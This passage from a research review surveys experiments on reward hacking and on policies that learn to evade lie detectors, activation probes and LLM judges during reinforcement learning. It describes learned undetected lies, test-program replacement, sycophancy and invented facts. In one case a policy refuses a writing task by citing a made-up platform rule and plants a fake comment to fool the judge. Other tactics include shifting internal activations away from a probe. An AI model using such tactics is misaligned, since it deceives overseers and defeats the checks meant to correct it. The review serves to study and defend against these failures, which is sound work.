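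Suppose a group of eight contains five honest attempts (reward 0), two attempts whose misbehavior the judge catches (−1 each) and one false test report that it misses (+1). The average reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so each honest attempt has an advantage of about 0.2, each caught attempt −1.5, and the false report 1.9. The update reinforces the false report nine times as strongly as each honest attempt. False reports then appear more often in later groups, where they earn high rewards again.

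A simplified model shows how this builds up. The policy starts with 90% honest attempts, 1% false test reports, and 9% spread over the other nine kinds of misbehavior. Each update multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Updates | Random errors: misbehaving | Random errors: flagged | Blind spot: misbehaving | Blind spot: flagged |
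|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 45 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 80 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 97% | under 0.1% |

The flagged rate falls almost to zero with both judges. With the judge that makes random errors, the policy really does improve. With the judge that has a blind spot, the flagged rate falls by 86% over the first 20 updates while misbehavior barely declines, and false test reports then dominate. The judge never changes, but its sensitivity on the policy's current episodes drops from 90% to 14% after 20 updates and to about 0.1% after 45. In this example, sensitivity measured before training is almost no help in predicting sensitivity afterward.

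This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve their score on it. The table also shows that the flagged rate remains a good guide throughout training if the judge's errors are random, because the policy can then lower it only by misbehaving less.

The training algorithm makes highly rewarded attempts more common, including some that earn high reward only because the judge missed something. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive or even representing that a judge exists.

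Real training groups can contain the same one-sided signal. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined GRPO training on programming tasks whose tests accepted some incorrect programs. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was wrong, so only incorrect code received a positive advantage.

### Evidence on random and systematic errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze random errors mathematically. If p is the probability of a bad response to a task, their simplified model of GRPO gives its rate of change as

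−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p falls toward zero, and random errors only slow this down. When J is negative, bad responses take over. The researchers trained a small model on Python tasks while flipping rewards at random, and its accuracy improved or declined as the model predicted.

The result is reassuring only if the judge is equally likely to miss every bad response. The blind-spot judge has an overall J of 0.9, which would predict success, but its J for false test reports alone is 0, so the penalty does nothing to discourage them. Rad and colleagues also point out that error rates can change during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction of the current update.

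Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that randomly flipped rewards are a poor model of real verifiers, which usually follow fixed rules and so repeat the same errors. Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by planting them in the verifier while training models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid that format.

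Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. Papers on verifiers call this error a false positive, but for a judge that looks for misbehavior it corresponds to a miss. When the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that model, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct verifier.

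In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers close to the correct one, then changed it to accept close answers on only one side. The changed verifier made fewer errors before training, but training against it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model consistently toward answers that were too high or too low.

A model that grades its own answers can run into a similar problem. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that policy-dependent errors did much more harm than independent errors at the same rate, and that wrongly granted rewards did more harm than wrongly withheld ones. Correcting only some of the wrongly granted rewards helped more than correcting all of the wrongly withheld ones.

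Random errors can also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it scored with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

### What the mechanism requires

Training can reinforce behavior in a judge's blind spot only if the policy produces that behavior at least once. Rad and colleagues show that in their model, a strategy with zero initial probability can never appear. But training includes so many attempts that even very rare behavior is likely to occur. If one attempt in 100,000 falls in the blind spot, a validation set of 1,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing an example, while a training run of a million attempts would contain about ten.

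Training may not reinforce a trigger phrase that appears only a few times. In the arithmetic experiments, rare trigger phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers faded during training because the verifier still rewarded correct answers. Rare phrases that accompanied correct answers often spread. A blind spot is therefore more dangerous if the policy can exploit it while still doing most of the task well.

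The behavior must also be learnable, meaning that the policy can repeat it on other tasks. For example, a policy can learn to claim that it ran tests, but if a judge misses misbehavior only in Welsh conversations, the policy can't make other conversations Welsh because it doesn't choose the user's language. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors tied to particular inputs gradually reduce accuracy or have limited effects, whereas errors that the policy can trigger can cause collapse. In one study they cover, Zhang found that programming tests that let incorrect programs pass inflated the training reward but didn't affect accuracy on held-out problems. This may be because the incorrect programs shared no pattern that the policy could learn.

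The missed behavior doesn't have to be the reason for the high reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation from evolutionary biology to reinforcement learning. For a trait visible in a model's outputs, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(w, s)

where s measures the trait in an output and w is the factor by which an update changes that output's probability. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in the outputs that training reinforces, whatever the reward was meant to encourage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

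Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model learned to follow almost every incorrect suggestion in the test. The same process could teach a policy to leave out incriminating notes, even though the developer never meant to reward the omission.

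## Training experiments in which a detector penalizes misbehavior

When flagged episodes lose reward, the model being trained can learn to misbehave less or to avoid being flagged. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized a model when a judge found plans for reward hacking in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its plans and continued to hack. Two later projects studied when a penalty produces better behavior and when it produces evasion, using tasks where researchers could check whether a response was honest.

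### Rewarding undetected lies

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 model-written examples. Each contains background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model runs an entertainment app whose log shows that it recommended age-inappropriate content to minors. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background information, so the label doesn't depend on intent.

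The experiment imitates a developer who relies mostly on cheap raters and sends only suspicious answers to experts. Cundy and Gleave identified suspicious answers with an activation detector, often called a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They trained it on 5% of the examples, and its AUROC on the rest was 0.993.

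The researchers used fixed rewards instead of raters. A lie that the detector missed earned 2, a truthful answer earned 1, and a lie that it caught earned −1. The researchers converted these rewards into preferences between pairs of answers. An undetected lie had a 73% chance of being preferred to a truthful answer, and by the same formula a caught lie had a 12% chance. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to score highly on that reward model. GPT-4o, one of the models that had written the dataset, labeled the trained models' answers as truthful or deceptive. It agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers.

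If the detector's sensitivity is s, the average reward for a lie is

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

Telling the truth always earns 1, even after a false alarm, because the experts recognize the truth. Lying therefore earns more than telling the truth on average only if sensitivity is below one third, which matches the incentive inequality. At a sensitivity of 70%, a lie earns −0.1 on average.

The trained models behaved very differently from this prediction. When the detector's sensitivity fell below roughly 70 to 75%, more than 85% of their answers were deceptive. One model trained with a 57% sensitive detector lied in 93 of 100 test answers, while one trained with a 95% sensitive detector lied in eight. The exact threshold is uncertain, since an appendix gives about 60% for the same type of reward model, but that is still well above one third.

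### Why average payoffs gave the wrong prediction

The one-third threshold assumes that the policy's lies are as easy to catch as the lies in the dataset, but the policy can learn to tell only lies that the detector misses. Each of those lies gets a reward of 2, no matter how many other lies the detector catches. At any sensitivity below 100%, some lies are therefore still rewarded more than the truth, so it is unclear why training with a sensitive detector produced honest models at all.

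Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that undetected lies become too rare to learn from. The policy received scores from a reward model rather than the detector's verdicts, and the reward model had to learn from the labeled pairs how missed lies differ from caught ones. A detector with 95% sensitivity misses only one lie in 20. To examine this, the researchers trained a second reward model to predict the exact reward for each answer. It identified about 70% of the undetected lies when the detector's sensitivity was around 60%, but almost none when sensitivity was near 100%.

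The second reward model also made the policies less honest. They remained deceptive until the detector's sensitivity rose above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. A more accurate reward model reproduces the labels more closely, including the high reward for undetected lies.

This explanation is probably incomplete. As sensitivity fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognized rose from 35% to 55%, but the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest improvement in recognition could cause such a large increase by itself. Reinforcement learning may amplify its effect, as it did with the false test reports in the blind-spot example.

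*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) also found that average rewards at the start of training are a poor guide to the final model. The experiment rewarded a model either for declaring a program correct, which the checker could not verify, or for supplying an input that revealed a bug, which it could verify. Two reward schemes with the same expected reward at the start of training could produce an honest model or one that bluffed. With the real checker, the model could get better at finding bugs, so honesty could earn more reward as training went on. Random rewards with the same average gave the model no skill to improve. Adaptation during training therefore helped honesty in this experiment, although it helped deception in the experiment with the lie detector.

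### Off-policy training and the KL penalty

GRPO is an on-policy method, so the policy learns from answers it has just generated. Training can sample many lies and reinforce those that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is off-policy. It uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other, so the model does not generate and test its own lies during training.

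With the same labels, DPO kept the deception rate below 25% at realistic sensitivities. The rate rose gradually as sensitivity fell, rather than jumping suddenly as it did with GRPO. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO models learned how often the labels favored lies but not how to tailor a lie to the detector.

Off-policy training usually produces worse models than on-policy training. DolusChat can't show how much worse they would be, because it has no measure of answer quality apart from truthfulness. A developer training a model to write code or solve problems might be unwilling to give up on-policy learning.

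Another way to limit evasion is to keep the policy close to its starting point. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. A larger β penalizes any change more heavily. With a detector of about 68% sensitivity, values of β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while higher values reduced deception toward zero. At 91% sensitivity, β made much less difference.

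The KL penalty preserved honesty because the reference model was fairly honest. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 22% of its answers before any of this training, and the preparatory fine-tuning did not make it lie at a high rate. If the reference model had been mostly deceptive, the same penalty would have limited any improvement in honesty. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the most advanced reasoning models could use a strong KL penalty, since training methods for those models use increasingly low values of β.

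The evasive models could still be detected. When the training detector had 57% sensitivity, nearly all of the resulting model's lies scored below the cut-off used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower cut-off would have caught more lies but also caused more false alarms. The labels depended only on whether an answer crossed the cut-off, so training put little pressure on the policy to lower its scores further. The policy could lower its scores only by changing its text, not its internal activations, because the detector read the original model's activations on that text.

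### Automatic penalties and larger models

Sending every flagged answer to an expert is expensive. Cundy and Gleave also tried automatically giving every flagged answer −1, even if it was truthful. This would save 48,600 expert labels in their typical setup. The results were similar until sensitivity exceeded 90%, when deception increased again in preliminary tests. False alarms were common at that sensitivity, and the penalties on truthful answers may have given the reward model more information about what the detector reacts to. The increase came mainly from one trained model, so it could be due to chance.

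Larger models could make the problem better or worse. Activation detectors tend to be more accurate on them, but larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that models of every size moved about equally far from their starting points.

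With a 99% sensitive detector, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's. The lower rate in the largest model is encouraging, but 14% is still high given that the detector was far more sensitive than most judges are on agent transcripts. When the detector was highly sensitive, automatically rejecting flagged answers worked about as well as expert review.

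Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that the detector needs training examples similar to the material it will label. A detector trained on a different dataset could raise too many false alarms to be practical. This would be a serious problem for a developer who wants to catch deception in new kinds of episodes, where labeled examples are scarce.

### Penalizing reward hacks during reinforcement learning

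In the DolusChat experiments, the detector labeled a fixed dataset before reinforcement learning began. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, applied detectors to each new attempt while training Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO. They used three environments with deliberate flaws:

- In the coding environment, the model could replace the program that tested its solution with one of its own. A working solution and a successful hack both earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for code that compiled.
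- In the medical environment, the model answered patients who suggested a diagnosis. A correct answer earned 1, but agreeing with a wrong suggestion still earned 0.5.
- In the biography environment, the reward gave double weight to the number of factual claims. The model could raise its score by inventing facts.

The researchers ran each setup ten times with the training examples in different orders. Without a detector, every run on the standard coding problems ended in reward hacking. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model's code became so poor that its success rate fell below half its original level.

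The main judge was Qwen3 235B, a model with nearly 60 times as many parameters as the policy. Its instructions described reward hacking in general but not the particular flaw. It was right on 86% of stored coding examples. The policy lost 3 points when it was flagged, the same number it gained for a correct solution. Most runs still ended in hacking, whether the researchers used this judge or an activation detector trained on unrelated examples of deception.

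### Random errors compared with real ones

To test whether the judge's accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues built simulated judges from the correct labels. They flipped 10% of the labels at random for one judge and 30% for another, so the judges were 90% and 70% accurate. The simulated judges matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and at preserving what the model learned about coding.

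Average rewards explain only part of this result. Around the time hacking increased sharply, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems. With the 90% accurate judge, an honest attempt therefore earned 0.5 for compiling and an average of 1.05 for correctness, and lost an average of 0.3 to false alarms, for a total of 1.25. A hack earned 3.5 minus an average penalty of 2.7, or 0.8. The table gives the same calculation for the 70% accurate judge and for Qwen3 235B at the error rates measured before training.

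| Judge | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B before training | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In training, Qwen3 235B did not discourage hacking much better than the 70% accurate simulated judge, although on these figures it should have. The simulated judge made random errors, whereas the real judge consistently missed some kinds of hacking, which the policy could exploit.

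Even before any adaptation, the real judge caught only 67% of hacks, which left the rewards for hacking and honest work almost equal. Learned evasion therefore does not fully explain its failure. A developer who knew only the judge's 86% accuracy would not have seen how weak the incentive for honest work was.

### Evasion that transferred to other judges

Wong and colleagues took the first three runs trained against Qwen3 235B and had three judges that were not used in the training score the same responses. The table compares how well each judge performed on stored examples with how much accuracy it later lost.

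| Judge | Accuracy before | Sensitivity before | False alarm rate before | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 86% | 67% | 4% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 11% | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 5% | 33 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 4% | 30 |

Some of this loss may come from the changing mix of responses. Qwen3 235B was much better at recognizing clean responses than at catching hacks, so its accuracy would fall as hacks became more common even if its error rates stayed the same. If every response were a hack, its accuracy would equal its sensitivity, 18 points lower than before. For DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, the changing mix could account for at most 3 and 5 points, respectively, so nearly all of their loss must have come from hacks that were harder to recognize or from more false alarms.

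Held-out judges lost less accuracy than the judge used in training, but they would still have missed much of the hacking. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs. The 95% interval for GLM 5.1, for example, is 12 to 48 points. Wong and colleagues add that stronger judges or better instructions might reduce how well the evasion transfers to held-out judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar effect in two of three runs in which a model's own verdicts supplied the reward.

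The policy mostly exploited weaknesses that a person could easily understand. Hacks the judge missed were more likely than those it caught to come with reassuring explanations or look like ordinary testing. These features became more common during training against the judge, even though it had instructions not to trust explanations. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's errors, so correcting any one of them would probably not have solved the problem.

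### Stronger judges

Performance on the stored examples did not predict which judge would work best in training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost identical accuracy, sensitivity and false alarm rates before training, but models trained against GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of test problems. Those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, only slightly more than the original model. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking, though this pattern is tentative because it is based on only four judges.

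Letting the judge reason before giving a score improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's. With reasoning turned on, GLM 5.1 seemed more easily misled by comments that justified the hack, so developers can't assume that a longer analysis will make a judge harder to fool.

### How policies evade activation detectors

A policy can evade an activation detector by producing responses that the detector already misjudges, or by changing its own internal activations so that the same kind of response gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing the detector's scores when the trained policy and the original model processed the same text, so any difference had to come from changes inside the policy.

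The policy first learned to write hacks that the detector missed. Its internal activations shifted after hacking had become common. The shift was concentrated near the layer that the detector read, although the policy received only a lower reward and no direct information about that layer. Evasion through shifted activations was impossible in Cundy and Gleave's experiments because the detector read a fixed copy of the original model.

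A detector trained on hacks from the same environment did better. The researchers trained it on three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the detector. None of the repeated runs ended in hacking, and the policy's activations did not shift away from the detector. In seven new runs, the detector still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original detector. Repeating a completed run with such a detector would be too expensive for most developers, and the result does not fully carry over to a run with the same tasks in a different order.

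Activations can shift even when the policy isn't hacking. In one run with a low cut-off, the detector initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms. The policy gradually reduced these flags to almost zero without visibly changing its behavior. Afterward, the detector caught only 48% of stored examples of hacking, down from 89%. A developer watching the outputs would have seen a successful run and might not have discovered the weakened detector until the model later began to hack.

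### Penalty strength and cut-offs

A weak penalty may not stop misbehavior, but a strong one can make avoiding the detector more rewarding than doing the task. Wong and colleagues measured the size of the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 updates. Larger relative penalties were associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65), but also, for activation detectors, with larger shifts in the policy's activations. When penalties were small or rare, the policy hacked despite them and didn't need to evade the detector.

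The most aggressive setup used a penalty proportional to the activation detector's score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of these runs, the policy stopped solving problems and produced trivial or meaningless responses that the detector did not flag, because nearly every ordinary response lost some reward while a useless one lost almost none. Such collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 training runs.

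Lowering the cut-off catches more hacks but penalizes more honest work. The table shows this trade-off for the activation detector in the coding environment, measured on stored examples.

| Intended false alarm rate | Actual false alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 40% | 88% |

The intended rates came from the unrelated deception examples used to develop the detector. At the lowest cut-off, the actual rate was four times the intended one. Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they moved a lie detector to a new dataset. Even so, Wong and colleagues recommend a high-sensitivity setting, because many undetected hacks do more harm in training than occasional penalties for honest work. The same cut-off would be a poor choice for reporting how often a model misbehaves, unless the developer corrected for the false alarms.

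### Penalty compared with screening

Screening drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them. With activation detectors, screening prevented the shift in the policy's activations, because the policy gained nothing from lowering the detector's score on a response it would otherwise flag. But hacking still occurred through responses the detector had misjudged from the start. With judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

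Even when the researchers used perfect labels to screen out every successful hack from training, the policy learned to hack in four of ten runs. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the test program and its solution was incorrect. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the policy learned to replace the tests as a habit. Other attempts failed and earned little reward, but the policy received no penalty for them.

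This resembles the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe, in which training reinforces a behavior because it occurs alongside something rewarded. A judge that screens for harmful outcomes can therefore let the underlying behavior spread. For example, if an agent disables a safety check and still completes its task correctly, a developer who screens out only episodes that end in damage might reinforce disabling the check. Wong and colleagues addressed this by combining screening with a lower cut-off, so the detector also removed many of the attempts that fell outside the strict definition.

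### Easier tasks

Making the tasks easier reduced hacking without any change to the judge. The original model solved 20% of the hard coding problems and 49% of the problems in an easier set. Without monitoring, hacking became dominant in all ten runs on the hard set but in 60% of runs on the easy set. When it occurred on the easy set, it appeared about 70 updates later on average, and the final models solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

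Easier problems might reduce hacking because they leave less to gain from it. Before penalties, a successful hack earns 3 points more than a failed honest attempt but no more than a successful one. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, hacking gains an average of 2.4 points, and if they succeed 49% of the time, it gains about 1.5. A judge with the same error rates can deter hacking more easily when the gain is smaller. The researchers continued the runs on the easy set for twice as long and saw little change, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking. But developers often want to train on difficult tasks, because models can learn the most from them, and may not be able to replace them.

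### Results in the other environments

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in the medical and biography environments. They lowered the cut-offs, made the tasks easier, used a more capable judge, and, for activation detectors, replaced penalties with screening. The reductions below are in percentage points, relative to training without a detector.

| Environment | Detector | Reduction in hacking with the changes |
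|---|---|---|
| Medical | Judge | 23.2 |
| Medical | Activation detector | 22.4 |
| Biography | Judge | 86.2 |
| Biography | Activation detector | 9 |

In the medical environment, the judge and the activation detector both reduced sycophancy to the level that the model reached when trained without the flaw. Using the judge caused no loss of performance, while using the detector caused a loss of 1.2 points. With its very low cut-off, the detector caught 75% of sycophantic answers in stored examples but also flagged 48% of the others. Screening still worked here despite so many false alarms because enough answers remained for the model to learn from.

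The activation detector worked much less well on biographies. It caught 68% of invented biographies in its test examples, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became established during training. Making the tasks easier and using screening slightly worsened the result here, although both had seemed useful in the coding experiments. The lower cut-off and the more capable model were essential for the judge.

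Suppressing the hack only partly made up for the flawed reward. In biographies from models trained with the improved judge, 32% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 23% for the original model and 11% after unmonitored training. When the researchers removed the flaw from the reward instead, 49% were correct. If a developer knows about a flaw, fixing it is more effective than training a model not to exploit it.

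### How far the results extend

Evasion is easier to measure in these experiments than in most alignment training, because Wong and colleagues chose the flaws and could usually identify a hack afterward. In the medical and biography environments, they relied on language models to identify hacks, though the models' judgments matched people's on 96% of 50 medical answers and 88.5% of 139 factual claims. In ordinary training, the developer may not know which misbehavior to look for, and both the judge and a later audit may miss it.

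Qwen3-4B is also a very small model, and it answered without written reasoning. A more capable policy might find subtler ways to evade a judge, though the judge might also have fewer weaknesses to exploit if it were more capable. The Llama results at 405 billion parameters are encouraging for larger models, but they come from using an activation detector to label a fixed set of answers, so they don't show what happens when a judge penalizes a similarly large model's own episodes throughout training.

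Many evaluations of detectors do not include models trained against the detector. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors on models of different sizes, is one of these, and it suggests that stronger claims about reliability may require such models. It also found that detectors can perform much worse when a model has learned to lie through training than when it is instructed to lie.

Few experiments have penalized deception in generated conversations, the setting closest to Bloom and Petri. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Another model played the buyer. At each turn, a language model estimated what the buyer believed about the house, and the researchers compared those beliefs with the facts. The penalty depended on how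 much further from the truth the conversation had moved the buyer's beliefs.

Before training, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of deception on 60 dialogues. Training reduced the deception score from 0.42 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to a different version of Llama, which scored 0.49. The average task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, though results varied widely between conversations.

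Abdulhai and colleagues measured the result with the same metric they had used as the penalty. The score would have fallen whether the seller had become more honest or had learned to mislead buyers in ways that the metric missed. Human ratings of conversations with the trained seller could help show which happened, if the raters knew the facts about the house.

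## Training experiments in which a judge decides the whole reward

When a judge's verdict is the whole reward, a policy can earn it by persuading the judge without doing the task. Developers rely on these rewards for work that no program can check, such as essays, advice or open-ended research. To find out whether the policy is learning the task or learning to persuade the judge, researchers need a second, more trustworthy way to grade its answers, so they can see whether that grade also rises as they train on the judge's verdicts.

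Human judges can be just as vulnerable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people its answers were correct without making them correct more often.

### Judging mathematics with and without an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained language models on competition mathematics. A judge read each solution and decided whether it was correct, and that decision was the reward. The researchers also had the true answers, which they used to measure the policy's accuracy and to train another policy for comparison.

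In every setup tested, a policy trained on the judge's verdicts alone learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. A developer without the true answers would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell when to stop training.

The researchers then added an opponent, a second model that criticized the policy's solution. The judge read the whole exchange before deciding. The opponent must argue as strongly as possible against the solution, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that it may lie to do so. After training, the developer keeps only the policy's first answer, so the opponent matters only for its effect on the reward.

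With an opponent, accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy reached with the judge alone and the best reached with the true answers. For example, if those figures were 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%. This comparison favors the judge alone because it uses the policy's peak accuracy, and in practice a developer would probably train past that peak. Preventing the later decline may matter more than reaching a higher peak.

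The opponent also learned to manipulate the judge. It pointed out real mistakes, but it wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs without a limit on its visible output, accuracy collapsed, so the researchers capped the length of the criticism shown to the judge, but not of the opponent's private reasoning. The opponent has an advantage because it goes second and can fit its criticism to the solution, while the policy must prepare for criticism it hasn't seen. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the cap may also keep out substantive criticism and let subtle errors through.

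Debate could similarly help a judge that labels misbehavior. An opponent might point out that a coding agent never ran the tests it described. But an opponent that earns reward for every flag would also learn to make clean episodes look bad, and more false alarms would weaken the incentive to behave well. The method also requires both models to try to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

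For tasks without known answers, they suggest measuring success with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. An experiment by researchers at Meta and Yale shows how this check can fail.

### A stronger judge that was also fooled

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They had it score about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9 and used the scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They then trained policies against these judges with GRPO and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 separate requests at different points in training.

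Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and Liu and colleagues had trained them to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores.

Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually earned almost perfect rewards from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, although a strong one had kept models honest in the lie-detector experiments.

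Policies trained against the reasoning judges got much higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive it. The scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then climbed quickly.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it from writing text. It then added a line that appeared to mark the end of the response, followed by a comment that the response had "correctly refused the task". Finally, it made up a rule prohibiting exactly what the user had asked for. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

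Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in early runs and had written the judge's instructions to guard against them. They tried several more changes, including rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The same policy also won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model. The much more capable Gemini 2.5 won 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy won only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. One of its tricks was to add requirements to the user's request, choosing ones that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements and favor the policy's answer.

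This shows that a small policy can find weaknesses in a much stronger judge without training against it. The tricks may not fool every judge, though. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two may share weaknesses, and the Qwen policies trained against the same kind of judge did worse on the benchmark.

### Agreement before training and results afterward

Before any policy trained against the small judges, Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but also accounts for how far apart two scores are. The table gives alpha multiplied by 100.

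| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

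A judge's agreement didn't predict the outcome of training. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement produced policies that gpt-oss-120b ended up scoring poorly. Two reasoning judges had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results, depending on whether they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

One explanation is that a judge trained to imitate another judge's reasoning also acquires some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the imitation also fools the original. The other small judges had different weaknesses, so tricks that worked on them didn't work on gpt-oss-120b, and its falling scores revealed the problem. When the two judges shared a weakness, the final scores looked excellent. High scores from a held-out judge can therefore be misleading if it resembles the judge used in training.

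This also complicates the paper's finding that longer reasoning makes a better judge. Qwen3-8B judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning on average agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than judges that wrote about 40 (89.3 compared with 79.9). Policies trained with the longer-reasoning judges also had higher final scores. But if those policies earned their scores by deceiving gpt-oss-120b, the scores aren't evidence that the judges' longer reasoning improved the policies' answers.

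### Training a detector against an attacker

Both teams kept the judge fixed while the policy adapted to it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent the judge is. One response is to train the detector on attacks before the real training begins.

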